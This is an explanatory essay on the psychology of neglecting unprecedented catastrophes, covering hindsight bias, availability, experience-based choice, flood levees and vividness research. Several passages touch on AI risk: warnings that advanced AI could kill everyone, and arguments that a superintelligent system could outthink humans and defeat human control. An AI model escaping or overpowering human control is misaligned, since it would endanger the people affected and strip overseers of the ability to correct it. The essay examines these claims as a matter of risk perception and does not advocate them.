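# Why catastrophic technology risks are hard to envision before they happen, and how this affects decision-makers

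## What does it mean to say that a catastrophe was hard to envision?

A catastrophic risk is the possibility of a mass disaster or something worse, up to human extinction. Nature has always posed such risks, and since the middle of the twentieth century people have added others, several of them without precedent. Nobody has lived through a full-scale nuclear war, and no loss of control over an artificial intelligence (AI) system has yet killed people on a mass scale. An insurer can price car accidents by counting millions of past ones, but governments have to set rules for nuclear weapons and AI without any such record of the worst outcome.

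Such a decision involves two roles. A decision-maker is a person or body whose choice changes the size of a risk, such as a developer, a regulator or a government. A risk-bearer is anyone who would suffer the harm. One person can be both, such as an engineer who lives next to the reactor she runs, but most of the people a large technology could harm have no part in decisions about it.

After a disaster that took everyone by surprise, commentators tend to blame a "failure of imagination". They use this one phrase for three failures that have different causes and need different remedies.

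### Three failures under one name

Decision-makers can fail to account for a catastrophe in three ways. In a failure of conception, they never think of the event. In a failure of estimation, they think of it but judge it too unlikely to matter. In a failure of weighing, they accept that it is likely enough to matter but still give it no weight when they choose.

All of them turn up in the 9/11 Commission's *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter from the official American inquiry into the attacks of September 11, 2001. The Commission found failures "in imagination, policy, capabilities, and management", and under imagination it gathered quite different things:

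- **Conception.** A commission on aviation security under Vice President Al Gore, which President Clinton set up in 1996, canvassed experts in and out of government and wrote a report that did not mention suicide hijackings or aircraft as weapons.
- **Estimation.** In August 1999 intelligence analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) did list a suicide hijacking by Osama bin Laden's network among their scenarios, but judged it unlikely, because it would leave the hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners.
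- **Weighing.** Presidents Clinton and Bush both told the Commission that they understood bin Laden was a danger, yet the country had put orders of magnitude more effort into containing Serbia in the late 1990s than it put into al-Qaeda.

Real cases are less clear-cut. Although the Gore commission left out the use of aircraft as weapons, the White House official Richard Clarke ran a paper exercise in 1998 in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it at Washington. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it, partly because it seemed too unrealistic. So "nobody conceived of it" usually means that the people responsible for the decision didn't conceive of it. The example of weighing isn't clear-cut either. The 9/11 Commission doubted that either president grasped how many people al-Qaeda might kill. Clarke himself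 wrote of "hundreds" of dead Americans in a note of September 4, 2001 that asked the national security adviser to picture the day after an attack. This was an error in estimating the size of the harm, not its probability.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2008 survey, *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, gives the example of a gamble that pays $10 with a probability of 98% and loses $1,000 with a probability of 2%. The expected loss is 0.02 × $1,000 = $20 a round and the expected gain is 0.98 × $10 = $9.80, so a player loses $10.20 per round on average. It will not feel that way, because someone who plays twenty rounds has about a two-in-three chance (0.98 to the power of 20) of never losing. Yudkowsky cites a real case from the writer Nassim Taleb, in which a trader made close to $80 million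 over six years without a bad quarter, then lost $300 million in a single catastrophe.

Each failure affects the decision differently. A player who never conceives of the loss expects to gain $10 a round. A player who conceives of it but puts its chance at 0.5% expects to gain $4.95. The gamble looks good to anyone who puts the chance of loss below roughly 1%, so underestimating it by about one percentage point is enough to make a bad bet look attractive. A player who fails at weighing calculates the expected value correctly but plays anyway.

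If the decision-maker collects the $10 and someone else pays the $1,000, she gains $9.80 a round on average and loses nothing. She may see the danger perfectly well. Her problem is a conflict of interest, although from the outside her conduct looks just like a failure of imagination. Picturing the loss more vividly would not necessarily end that conflict.

Expected loss is a limited guide. It treats a 1% chance of a million deaths as equal to 10,000 certain deaths, and many people reject that. It also assumes that good and bad outcomes average out over time, which they cannot do if one bad outcome makes recovery impossible. But it shows why a small probability alone is no reason to ignore a harm.

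### From the hydrogen bomb to AI

The idea that people can build technology whose consequences they cannot fully imagine is older than the psychological research that now supports it. The German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders (1902–1992) gave the idea its best-known form in *The Obsolescence of the Human* (1956). Dawsey (2026), in *Prometheanism & Human Obsolescence*, quotes the central claim from a recent English translation: "We can make hydrogen bombs but are insufficiently able to imagine the consequences". Anders called this the Promethean gap, after the Titan who gave people fire. He thought that each human faculty has its own limits, and that machines expand what people can make and do but leave their ability to imagine, feel and take responsibility about the same, so that people can bomb hundreds of thousands of others and be unable to mourn them.

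In his essay "Commandments in the Atomic Age", excerpted on the website Aphelis, Anders wrote that the people who control the bomb are as incompetent as everyone else, since all of them "are unable to conceive what we can construct". He thought nobody was to blame for this gap, but that people could work against it, and he told them to force themselves to feel fear in proportion to the danger. The Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes him as telling people to "have the courage to be afraid".

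Anders's diagnosis is philosophical, and he did not test it empirically. Dawsey also criticizes its politics from a socialist standpoint, arguing that treating the gap as universal hides the difference between those who own and direct a technology and those who live under it, and leaves out competition and profit. This objection is strong because a firm that gains from a dangerous product has a reason to make it even if its directors can fully imagine the consequences.

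Jean-Pierre Dupuy, a French philosopher, took Anders's thought in another direction. In *Enlightened Doomsaying and the Concern for the Future*, he argues that the obstacle is disbelief. He describes defenders of the precautionary principle as holding that people fail to act on catastrophes because they do not know enough. Dupuy replies that people can know something with certainty and still not believe it. His main example is global warming, which scientists had made public more than a quarter of a century before he wrote. He takes another example from Primo Levi, who tried to explain why many European Jews refused to the very end to believe in industrial extermination by citing an old German adage: "Things whose existence is not morally possible cannot exist."

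Dupuy illustrates his solution with a parable by Anders. Noah, tired of announcing a flood that nobody takes seriously, puts on mourning clothes and walks into the city. A crowd asks him who has died. He tells them that they have, and when they ask when it happened, he answers that it happened tomorrow. That evening a carpenter comes to his workshop and offers to help build the ark so that the prophecy "may become false". Noah treats the disaster as if it has already happened so that people will believe in it enough to stop it. Dupuy admits that this is paradoxical. If the future is fixed, nobody can prevent the disaster, but if it is open, the disaster becomes one possibility among many again and people stop taking it seriously. Hans Jonas made the practical point that people prophesy doom in order to avert it.

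Disbelief, in the terms used above, is a failure of weighing. The climate example does not establish disbelief, because someone may fully believe a climate forecast and still decline to pay for emissions cuts whose benefits go mostly to others.

The 9/11 Commission brought the subject from philosophy into government in 2004. It wanted agencies to find a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination", with analysts regularly working out how an enemy might strike and which signs would reveal the attack.

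Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, then connected the question to experimental psychology. He surveyed research on heuristics, the mental shortcuts that give people quick and mostly good answers, and on biases, the systematic errors those shortcuts produce. One such shortcut is the availability heuristic, by which people judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. He infers that people may tend to underestimate the risk of an extinction event because humanity has never experienced one. His evidence comes from experiments on subjects such as causes of death, dice and insurance rather than extinction, and some of the biases he describes make people overestimate a danger.

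*The tragedy of the uncommons* (Wiener, 2016) provides the fullest framework for explaining why rare catastrophes are neglected. Wiener contrasts them with the tragedy of the commons, in which many users each have a reason to deplete a shared resource such as a fishery. Societies can learn from experience to manage a fishery, but rare catastrophes give them no such practice. Wiener attributes the resulting neglect to three causes. Unavailability means that people have no examples to recall, mass numbing means that their concern dulls as the number of victims grows, and underdeterrence means that the prospect of penalties does too little to restrain those who could cause the disaster. Only the first two are psychological, and underdeterrence would occur even if people could imagine the catastrophe perfectly.

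Wiener argues that the inability to learn from experience is a better reason for early precaution than uncertainty, which officials usually cite, because much that is uncertain can safely be left to trial and error. He also finds that the public worries less than experts do about rare catastrophes, though it often worries more about familiar dangers. If he is right, a lack of public concern is poor evidence that a new technology is safe.

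People are still using these arguments in 2026. When Jacob Coxon quit the AI company Anthropic that September, he warned that many of the people who build advanced AI believe it could kill everyone within the decade. The New York Times responded with an editorial that recalled how nations had restrained nuclear weapons, and argued that society can restrain a dangerous innovation "once it decides to". An essay in the British magazine Prospect draws on Anders to question that phrase. It argues that a society has to recognise a danger before it can decide to act, and that loss of control over an AI system has no equivalent of the mushroom cloud, while benefits such as cured diseases, abundance and settlements on other planets are easy to picture. The essay acknowledges that money and rivalry between states also drive development, but argues that they do not fully explain why those in charge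 can see continuing as the courageous choice.

Thomas Friedman, a columnist at the New York Times, made a related case in the same month. He blamed both September 11 and COVID-19 on a failure of imagination, feared another such failure over AI, and said he would rather raise a false alarm than fall victim to a real danger. But he uses the phrase loosely, because he concedes that government experts had prepared for such events "in theory". If so, somebody had imagined them, and the failure was in estimating or weighing the risks.

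### Why past disasters look predictable

Hindsight bias is the tendency, once an outcome is known, to think it was more predictable than it was. *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, reports the experiments that started research on this bias. The bias is a reason to distrust the reaction of anyone who now reads the FAA's 1999 paper and wonders how people could have missed it.

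In one experiment, students read a short account of an unfamiliar event, such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, with four possible outcomes. One group was not told how the event ended. Four other groups were each told that a different outcome was the true one, so three of the four were misinformed. Everyone then used the passage to estimate how probable each outcome had been. Students who were told no outcome gave a British victory a probability of 33.8%, while those told that the British had won gave it 57.2%. Across all the events and groups, students rated the reported outcome as more probable in all 24 such comparisons, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. Students who believed the British had won also rated a sentence saying that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" as far more relevant than others did.

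To test whether these students had simply learned something from the outcome, Fischhoff ran a second experiment in which he told 80 new students an outcome and asked them to answer as if they did not know it. Their estimates still exceeded those of the uninformed group in 13 of 16 cases, by an average of 9.2 points. In a third experiment, 94 students who had been told an outcome guessed what uninformed students had answered, and they overestimated how likely those students had thought the outcome was. Fischhoff also reports a study in which people estimated the chances of various events before President Nixon's 1972 trips to China and the Soviet Union. Weeks or months later, they remembered giving higher probabilities than they actually had to the events they believed had happened.

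FORRT's *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, an entry in a register of repeated experiments, lists three attempts to reproduce Fischhoff's result. Chen and colleagues succeeded in 2021, finding a sizeable gap of 0.60 standard deviations among 890 participants. The other two attempts failed. In one of them, reported in *Hindsight Bias* (2025), Seda and colleagues tested 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference, and only a small effect (0.12) when they pooled all their comparisons. However, Fischhoff's retrospective, *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), cites evidence from many other experiments and from real settings, including medical diagnosis and safety engineering. The bias is probably real, but short stories about a forgotten war may be an unreliable way to produce it.

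Hindsight bias can affect legal verdicts. In an experiment by Kamin and Rachlinski that Yudkowsky recounts, people judged whether a city should have paid someone to watch a drawbridge that could get blocked and cause a flood. They were to find the city negligent if the foreseeable chance of flooding exceeded 10%. Of those who knew only what the city had known, 76% thought a flood was too unlikely to justify precautions. When others were also told that a flood had happened, 57% found the city negligent. Explicit instructions to avoid hindsight bias hardly changed that figure, which was 56%.

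A past disaster is therefore poor proof, by itself, that somebody should have seen it coming. Fischhoff's later chapter *Hindsight bias* says that he took much of his inspiration from Roberta Wohlstetter's study of Pearl Harbor. The 9/11 Commission also quotes her observation that before the event a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Clarke told the Commission that warnings of terrorist threats had numbered in the tens of thousands, probably the hundreds of thousands. Competing warnings were also a problem in the case of the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded in 1986 because a rubber seal stiffened in the cold. Yudkowsky argues that to prevent the accident, engineers would have had to attend to every warning that looked as serious as the one about the seals, not only to that one.

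The difficulty of envisioning a catastrophe does not excuse every decision-maker. The FAA's analysts wrote down their reasoning in 1999, and it rested on a guess that hijackers would want to negotiate. The 9/11 Commission noted that other analysts could have helped assess that guess at the time. A fair judgement of a decision-maker starts with records like this one, which don't depend on anyone's memory, and with a count of similar warnings that were not followed by a disaster.

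### The view that people exaggerate new dangers

The opposing view also starts from that count. It holds that people overestimate unprecedented dangers more often than they neglect them, and its evidence is the many predicted catastrophes that never came. Writers about catastrophe can choose the darkest assumptions without noticing. The Breakthrough Institute's *After Revelatory Environmentalism* criticises Roy Scranton for this. He concluded that climate change had already doomed civilisation, and he treated an outdated and unrealistically extreme emissions scenario as a conservative forecast.

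Some experimental evidence suggests that a detailed story persuades people more than it should. Yudkowsky describes a study in which one group of professional forecasters rated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group rated the probability that this would happen and that Russia would also invade Poland. The second group gave a higher probability, although two events can never be more probable together than one of them alone. Telling people to try harder to imagine disasters may therefore make their estimates worse.

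False alarms can also do harm. Wiener himself warns that precaution against rare catastrophes can misplace priorities, and can even create another catastrophic risk while reducing the first. The investor Marc Andreessen goes further in a manifesto quoted by Prospect: "We believe any deceleration of AI will cost lives." If he is right, Friedman's preference for crying wolf would also lead to deaths, which should be counted in the expected losses.

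The attacks of 11 September 2001 killed nearly 3,000 people, but the record before then supported those who doubted that counterterrorism should focus on catastrophic attacks. Al-Qaeda had killed fewer than 50 Americans when the man who headed analysis at the CIA's Counterterrorist Center until 1999 wrote that it would be a mistake to redefine the work around "catastrophic" terrorism. He reasoned that most of the terrorism the country was likely to face would not be catastrophic, and he was right about most attacks.

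Jonas argued against mocking failed prophets, because people may have prevented the disaster by heeding the warning. In that case, in the words that Dupuy quotes, "To have been wrong may have been their merit." This is sometimes true, but as a general defence it would excuse any prophet. It applies only where somebody can show what people did in response to the warning and how that lowered the risk.

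If nobody acted to prevent a predicted disaster, how strongly its absence counts against the forecast depends on the probability the forecaster gave. Ten years without the disaster are very strong evidence against a forecast of 50% a year, because the chance of ten such years would have been about one in a thousand. If the forecast was 2% a year, that chance would have been 82%. Most warnings about unprecedented technologies that deserve attention are closer to the 2% forecast, so a record without disasters is only weak evidence for or against them.

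## Do people judge an event less likely because they cannot picture it?

Sometimes they do, but this well-known idea has limited direct evidence behind it. Most of the relevant experiments show that an event seems more likely after people have pictured it, and very few test what happens when people try to picture an event and fail. Research on people who learn about a risk from experience gives a stronger reason to expect them to neglect rare disasters, and that reason has little to do with imagination.

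### Recalling examples and constructing stories

*Availability* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1973) introduced the availability heuristic, in which people judge how frequent or likely something is by "the ease with which instances or associations could be brought to mind". They don't have to recall anything, only sense how easy it would be. That sense is quite accurate. In one study, 42 people had seven seconds to look at nine letters and guess how many words they could make from them in two minutes. Across sixteen puzzles, the average guess correlated almost perfectly (0.96) with the average number of words people actually made.

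Judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind usually works, since common things are easier to recall than rare ones. It fails when something other than frequency makes examples easy to recall. Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people whether each of five consonants, including K and R, appears more often as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common as the third letter, yet 105 people chose the first for most of them. Words that begin with K come to mind faster than words with K as the third letter.

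People can also construct examples instead of recalling them. Tversky and Kahneman asked 118 Israeli school students how many different committees of a given size could be formed from a group of ten people. There are 45 possible committees of two and 45 of eight, because each choice of two members leaves a different group of eight. But the students' estimates fell as the committees got bigger. Small committees are easier to construct mentally, and they overlap less.

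People cannot recall past examples of an event without precedent, so they have to imagine how it could happen. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people judge such an event by trying to build a story that leads to it from the present. If they find no reasonable story, the event is "deemed impossible or highly unlikely", and if they find a compelling one, it seems probable. Tversky and Kahneman expected people to consider only simple stories in which one or two obvious things change, and to assume that an opponent has less initiative and imagination than they do. The FAA's 1999 reasoning about hijackers fits this description well, but the match was found afterwards, so it doesn't test the theory.

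Tversky and Kahneman did not test this either. All ten of their studies used questions with a countable right answer, and they presented their thoughts on unique events as speculation. Even their letter study has another possible explanation. Most consonants are more common at the start of a word than in third position, and the researchers chose their five from the eight exceptions. Someone who applied the general rule would get all five wrong without trying to recall any words. When Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998) tested a wider range of letters, people's estimates did not follow ease of recall. The estimates looked more like the true frequencies, with high ones underestimated and low ones overestimated.

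### Tornadoes, strokes and the newspapers

The best-known evidence about real dangers comes from *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (Lichtenstein and colleagues, 1978). The researchers showed Americans pairs of causes of death, drawn from a list of 41, and asked which killed more people in the United States. About 80% chose accidents over strokes, though strokes killed almost twice as many. People also thought tornadoes killed more than asthma, which killed about twenty times as many. When participants estimated the number of deaths from each cause, they greatly overestimated rare causes such as botulism and underestimated common ones such as heart disease.

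Combs and Slovic (1979), in *Newspaper Coverage of Causes of Death*, looked for a source of these errors in two local newspapers, one in Oregon and one in Massachusetts. Diseases killed about a hundred times as many people as homicide, but the newspapers ran about three times as many articles on homicide as on disease. People broadly overestimated the causes that the newspapers over-reported. This fits the availability explanation, but it doesn't show that the coverage caused the errors, since editors may print what already frightens their readers.

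At least two rival explanations don't depend on news coverage or vivid memories. The first is that people who are unsure of a number tend to guess near the middle of the range they have in mind, so they overestimate small numbers and underestimate large ones. That would explain why people overestimated deaths from botulism and underestimated deaths from heart disease, but not why they ranked tornadoes above asthma. The second, from Benjamin and Dougan (1997), is that people answer for their own age group. Students have good reason to think of accidents before strokes, because accidents kill more people their age. When Benjamin and Dougan compared the estimates with death rates at the participants' own ages, they no longer found a systematic bias.

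Hertwig, Pachur and Kurzenhäuser (2005) compared several explanations of how people judge the frequency of risks. Two did best. One is that people count the cases they can recall among their family, friends and acquaintances. The other is that they have a rough sense of the true frequencies, but overestimate low ones and underestimate high ones. An explanation based on how easily the name of a risk comes to mind did worse. The results therefore support availability in a modest form, in which people judge frequency by counting remembered cases.

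In these studies, people overestimated the danger from tornadoes and botulism rather than neglecting it. Both are rare, but they do kill people and get reported in newspapers. Every cause on the list had killed people at some time. A catastrophe that has never happened has no past cases to count, so researchers studying how people judge such events had to ask them to imagine something.

### What trying to imagine an event does

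*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event* (Carroll, 1978) reports two experiments. In the first, conducted before the 1976 American presidential election, 97 students imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory gave him a better chance of winning than those who imagined a Ford victory did. In the second, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a successful college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict that the team would be invited to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better win-loss record, which does not fit well with the theory that imagining an event makes it seem more likely.

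Carroll also asked some students to explain the imagined event, and this had no further effect on how likely they thought it was. But when Levi and Pryor (1987) asked people about a debate between Ronald Reagan and Walter Mondale, thinking of reasons for the outcome raised its perceived probability, while picturing it did little. This matters for catastrophes because a believable account of how a city came to be ruined may be harder to supply than an image of the ruins.

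All these events were easy to picture, so they test only half of the claim. The other half depends heavily on one experiment designed to test it, reported in *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues, 2012, reprinted from 1985). The researchers invented an illness and told students it was spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms most people know, such as low energy, muscle aches and headaches. Others read about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as a vague sense of disorientation, a malfunctioning nervous system and an inflamed liver. Half of each group only read the description, and the other half also tried to imagine catching the disease and living with it for three weeks.

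Compared with students who only read about the disease, those who also imagined having it thought they were more likely to catch it when the symptoms were familiar, and less likely when the symptoms were obscure. Readers and imaginers had the same description, so the difference between them can't be explained by the symptoms themselves, although an inflamed liver may sound rarer than a headache. Trying to imagine the obscure symptoms, and presumably finding it difficult, lowered the students' estimates further.

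If this finding generalises, exercises that tell officials to picture a diffuse or technical disaster might leave them less worried than a memo would. It would also support the Prospect essay's point about the missing mushroom cloud. But the experiment used one invented illness on one campus, which is limited evidence for such a conclusion. Because the disease did not exist, no estimate of it could be right or wrong, so the experiment shows that the effort of imagining changes people's judgements but not whether it makes them less accurate.

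*From probability to plausibility in climate-risk scenarios* extends this idea to climate futures without precedent. It proposes that people can construct familiar sequences of events in their minds more easily than unprecedented ones. It also distinguishes a future's probability from its plausibility, which is roughly whether people can construct it and treat it as a basis for action. On this view, a minister might accept the number in a forecast and still be unable to use it. The problem would then lie in how the minister weighs the risk rather than in how likely they think it is. The proposal is a theoretical framework for researchers to test more than it is evidence.

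Describing an event in more detail does not always make people judge it more likely. In seven main experiments and six supplementary ones, Karmarkar and Kupor (2022) found that people judged an outcome less likely after they learned the probabilities of the separate pathways that led to it. Each pathway is necessarily less probable than the outcome, and these smaller numbers seem to lower people's estimates of the total. An official who asks how a disaster could happen and receives a list of pathways, each with a small probability, may therefore worry too little, even though she can picture every pathway.

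### Why eight examples can persuade less than three

Someone who finds examples easily usually finds many of them, so ordinary recall can't tell whether she relies on the ease or the number. In *Constructing perceptions of vulnerability*, published in 1998, Alexander Rothman and Norbert Schwarz separated the two. They asked male undergraduates to recall either three or eight things they did that raised, or lowered, their risk of heart disease. Three were easy to find and eight were hard. The men then rated their own risk. Schwarz (2005), in *When Thinking Feels Difficult*, gives the averages, where a higher number means a greater perceived risk:

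| What the men recalled | No family history of heart disease | Family history of heart disease |
|---|---|---|
| 3 risky behaviours | 3.9 | 4.6 |
| 8 risky behaviours | 3.1 | 5.8 |
| 3 protective behaviours | 3.1 | 5.4 |
| 8 protective behaviours | 4.3 | 3.8 |

Men without a family history of heart disease felt safer after listing eight risky habits than after listing three. They seem to have reasoned that if examples were so hard to find, they could not be doing much that was dangerous. Men with a family history felt more at risk the more risky habits they listed. Schwarz attributes the difference to motivation, arguing that people rely on how easy or difficult recall feels when a question matters little to them, and examine what they have actually recalled when it matters a lot.

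The men's intentions showed the same split. After listing eight risky habits, those with a family history of heart disease expressed a much stronger intention to change their behaviour (6.3) than those without one (2.8). A decision-maker who does not expect to suffer the harm from a technology resembles the men without a family history, and she may take her difficulty in thinking of ways it could fail as a sign that there are few. This is a tentative extrapolation from students and heart disease, but it suggests that distance from a danger may change how people think about it as well as how much they care.

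Difficulty also complicates the usual remedy for hindsight bias, which is to think of other ways events could have gone. Schwarz and his colleagues tested this remedy using the war between the British and the Gurkhas from Fischhoff's work. People who did not know the outcome gave it a probability of 48%, while people who knew it gave 58%. Asking informed people for two ways the war could have ended differently brought the figure to 54%, which was not a significant improvement. Asking for ten raised it to 68%, because alternatives were so hard to think of that the real outcome seemed more likely.

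The last few of the ten alternatives could simply have been poor ones. To test for this, the researchers asked everyone for five thoughts and had half of them furrow their brows, which produces a feeling of effort. The estimate rose to 69% among those who frowned while listing five alternative outcomes and fell to 38% among those who frowned while listing five reasons for the real outcome. In related work, the effect of difficulty disappeared when people could blame the difficulty on something else, such as background music.

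Findings of this kind have held up unevenly over the past decade, and results that depend on facial expressions deserve particular caution. Weingarten and Hutchinson (2018) pooled 263 studies of the basic comparison between few and many examples. They found a medium-sized effect and estimated that selective publication had inflated it by as much as a third. The effect is probably real, but the feeling of ease accounted for only a third to a half of what remained after correcting for that inflation.

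### Learning from years in which nothing happens

Imagination may matter less than experience. Psychologists use the term "decisions from experience" for choices based on outcomes people have experienced themselves, rather than on probabilities they have been told. The standard experiment is in *Decisions from Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig et al., 2004). One group read a description of two gambles, such as a certain loss of 3 points against a 10% chance of losing 32. Another group saw only two unlabelled buttons, and could press each as often as they liked to see its outcomes before making one choice that counted.

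The risky option is slightly worse on average, losing 3.2 points. Of the people who read the description, 36% chose it, compared with 72% of those who learned by pressing buttons. The button-pressers had typically pressed about fifteen times in all, or seven or eight times per button. Someone who tries the risky button seven times has a 48% chance (0.9 to the power of 7) of never seeing the loss, in which case the button seems never to lose points.

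Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig (2018) pooled more than 70,000 such choices by over 6,000 people and confirmed the gap between description and experience. The largest cause was that people drew too few samples to see the rare outcome. A smaller gap remained even among those who had seen it about as often as its probability predicted. This evidence is much stronger than that from any experiment on imagining, although the stakes were small and none of the losses were ruinous.

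The same arithmetic applies to a person's own experience. If an event has a 1% chance of happening each year, the chance of going thirty years without it is 0.99 to the power of 30, or 74%. About three people in four will have no instance to remember. Most of the rest will have experienced it once in thirty years, and if they rely on that experience, they will estimate the chance at over 3% a year, about three times too high. The average of everyone's estimates would be about right, but people who had never experienced the event would win a majority vote. A person would have to live for about 300 years to have a 95% chance of experiencing it at least once.

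When a danger strikes households separately, as fire does, the quarter that experience it can warn their neighbours. But for a disaster that would strike everybody at once, the 74% is the chance that nobody in the society remembers one at the end of the thirty years.

People can underweight a rare event without having tried and failed to picture it. Participants in the button experiments chose sensibly on the evidence they had, but that evidence was misleading. People who instead read a stated probability tend to give a rare outcome more weight than its probability warrants. A public that learns about a technology from warnings may therefore exaggerate a danger that engineers underweight after years of watching the technology run safely.

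When people have both a stated probability and years of experience, as many do, they tend to rely on the experience. When Lejarraga and Gonzalez (2011) gave people a full description of a gamble and also let them play it many times, their choices came to resemble those of people who had seen only the outcomes. People may likewise stop heeding an official warning after a long period in which nothing happens.

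### Floods and levees

The clearest example outside the laboratory is flooding. Tversky and Kahneman quote the geographer Robert Kates, whose 1962 study of American flood plains concluded that the people there were "very much prisoners of their experience". Recent floods appeared to set an upper limit on the losses they thought worth worrying about. Kates attributed much of the difficulty of improving flood control to people's inability to imagine a flood unlike any that had already occurred. These people could picture a flood but had trouble picturing one larger than the last, so having an example to recall can limit the imagination as well as help it.

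A levee, an embankment that keeps a river off the land, makes this worse. Suppose a town has a 10% chance of flooding each year, and engineers build a levee that only a much larger flood, with a 1% chance each year, can overtop. The chance of going thirty years without a flood rises from 4% to 74%. The town is safer, but it no longer has the small floods that reminded people they lived on land that floods. Families and businesses then move onto the protected land. If each house would suffer the same damage as before, the expected yearly loss returns to its old level once ten times as many houses stand behind the levee, and when the large flood comes, it destroys far more than any earlier one.

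Geographers call this the levee effect. By 1945, the American geographer Gilbert White had pointed out that flood losses were rising despite heavy spending on flood control. Building behind a levee doesn't prove that residents misjudge the risk. Someone who plans to sell in five years, or who expects the government to pay for repairs, may build there with an accurate idea of the levee's limits. Cheaper insurance and looser building rules also encourage people to settle there. Kates's interviews are better evidence of misjudgement than the construction is, because he asked people what they expected.

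Safety measures in other fields could have a similar side effect. Stopping every small accident also removes the examples people would have used to learn about large ones. This doesn't justify allowing small accidents, but people protected from them need another way to learn about the danger that remains.

### Robot films and missing accidents

Availability can push the other way whenever something other than experience supplies the examples. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that many of their readers would have felt an accidental nuclear war become more likely after seeing a film about one. They also noted that people dwell on extreme outcomes such as plane crashes, which makes those outcomes easier to bring to mind and so makes them seem more likely than they are. These were observations, not experiments. But if they are right, the same theory predicts neglect of a catastrophe that nobody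 has pictured and exaggeration of one that film-makers have pictured repeatedly. (Whether vivid messages make people act is a further question.)

Both predictions seem to apply to AI. Truong, Puranam and Koçak (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, used AI language models to break down arguments about AI from 463 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, an American series of long interviews with researchers, executives and others. They compared 1,072 pairs of opposing arguments on the risk of human extinction and looked for the earliest point at which each pair diverged. This was most often a claim about cause and effect (37% of cases), and it was a moral judgement in only about 1%. A recurring question was whether engineers can design how an advanced system behaves, or whether dangerous behaviour can emerge that they did not foresee.

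Each side also tried to explain what it saw as the other's mistake. Six speakers on the pessimistic side argued that people have no gut sense of the danger and are complacent because no catastrophe has happened yet. Two on the optimistic side argued that a century of stories about robot takeovers had taught people to see one as the logical next step. In effect, each side accuses the other of relying on availability, or how easily examples come to mind.

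Each accusation could be true of some people, and Truong and colleagues do not judge between them. Eight speakers on one podcast are weak evidence of how common either error is. Both claims could be tested. If missing examples cause complacency, engineers who have watched an AI system do something dangerous should rate the risk higher than equally informed colleagues who have not. If films cause the fear, people who have seen many of them should be more worried than others with the same technical knowledge, and their worries should resemble the films. Even a clear result would explain only why people hold a belief, and a fear that came from a film could still be of a real danger.

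In the catalogue of arguments, two optimistic speakers held that a valid probability requires earlier occurrences and a known mechanism, so nobody can properly assign one to an AI catastrophe. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist on the pessimistic side, argued that a superintelligent system would devise dangers far beyond what humans can imagine. If he is right, people should expect to lack a convincing story whether or not the danger is real, so the lack of one is very little evidence either way.

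Asking for a mechanism is still reasonable. If competent people search hard for a way a bridge could collapse and find none, that is evidence that the bridge is safe, because they know how bridges fail. A failed search is much weaker evidence when it depends on outthinking a more capable opponent. A beginner playing a chess grandmaster should expect to lose even though he can't describe how, because of the grandmaster's record against other players. A superintelligent system has no comparable record, so people who expect one to defeat human control have to argue from something else, such as the behaviour of present systems.

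## Do vivid images or large numbers make people take a catastrophe seriously?

Neither does so reliably. On average, vivid messages are slightly more persuasive than dull ones. But in 1983, about 100 million Americans watched a film about nuclear war, and their views on nuclear policy barely changed. Large numbers have limited effect because people's concern grows far more slowly than the number of people harmed.

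### Vivid messages and dull ones

Vivid information is emotionally interesting, concrete enough to provoke images, and close to the audience in time, in space or through the senses. The psychologists Richard Nisbett and Lee Ross described it this way in 1980, and most researchers follow them. A photograph of last night's fire in the next street has all three qualities. A film-maker can invent concrete and upsetting details for a disaster that has never happened, but will find it harder to make the disaster feel close.

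Nisbett and Ross thought that vivid information influences people more than dull information, partly because it is easier to recall. But when Shelley Taylor and Suzanne Thompson reviewed the experiments in 1982, they judged the effect to be "weak if existent at all". One possible explanation was that vivid messages work by catching attention, which makes little difference in a laboratory, where students have little else to attend to. Frey and Eagly (1993) tested this by letting some listeners attend to whatever they liked, and those listeners found the vivid message less persuasive than the dull one.

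Blondé and Girandola (2016), in *Revealing the elusive effects of vividness*, pooled 43 experiments with 7,575 participants and reached a more favourable result. Vivid messages moved attitudes by 0.31 standard deviations more than dull ones, and intentions to act by 0.39. A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers spread around the average. If answers follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person who received the vivid version will be more persuaded than a randomly chosen person who received the dull one about 59% of the time for attitudes and 61% for intentions. If vividness made no difference, this would happen 50% of the time.

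Even these estimates may be too high. When Blondé and Girandola removed the most extreme results, the averages fell to 0.17 and 0.22, which correspond to about 55% and 56%. They describe their findings as unchanged, but the effects shrank by almost half, though they remained statistically significant. The smaller experiments also tended to report larger effects, which can happen when researchers don't publish small studies that found no effect. A formal test for this problem fell just short of significance.

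The effect also varied a lot between experiments. In 8 of the 37 that measured attitudes, the dull version did better. Vividness did less to change attitudes when the topic was negative, such as a disease, than when it was positive, such as a product for sale. The difference of 0.41 was larger than the average effect of 0.31. Blondé and Girandola found no such difference for intentions. Still, few topics are more negative than a catastrophe, so 0.31 probably overestimates how much vividness changes attitudes in a warning about one.

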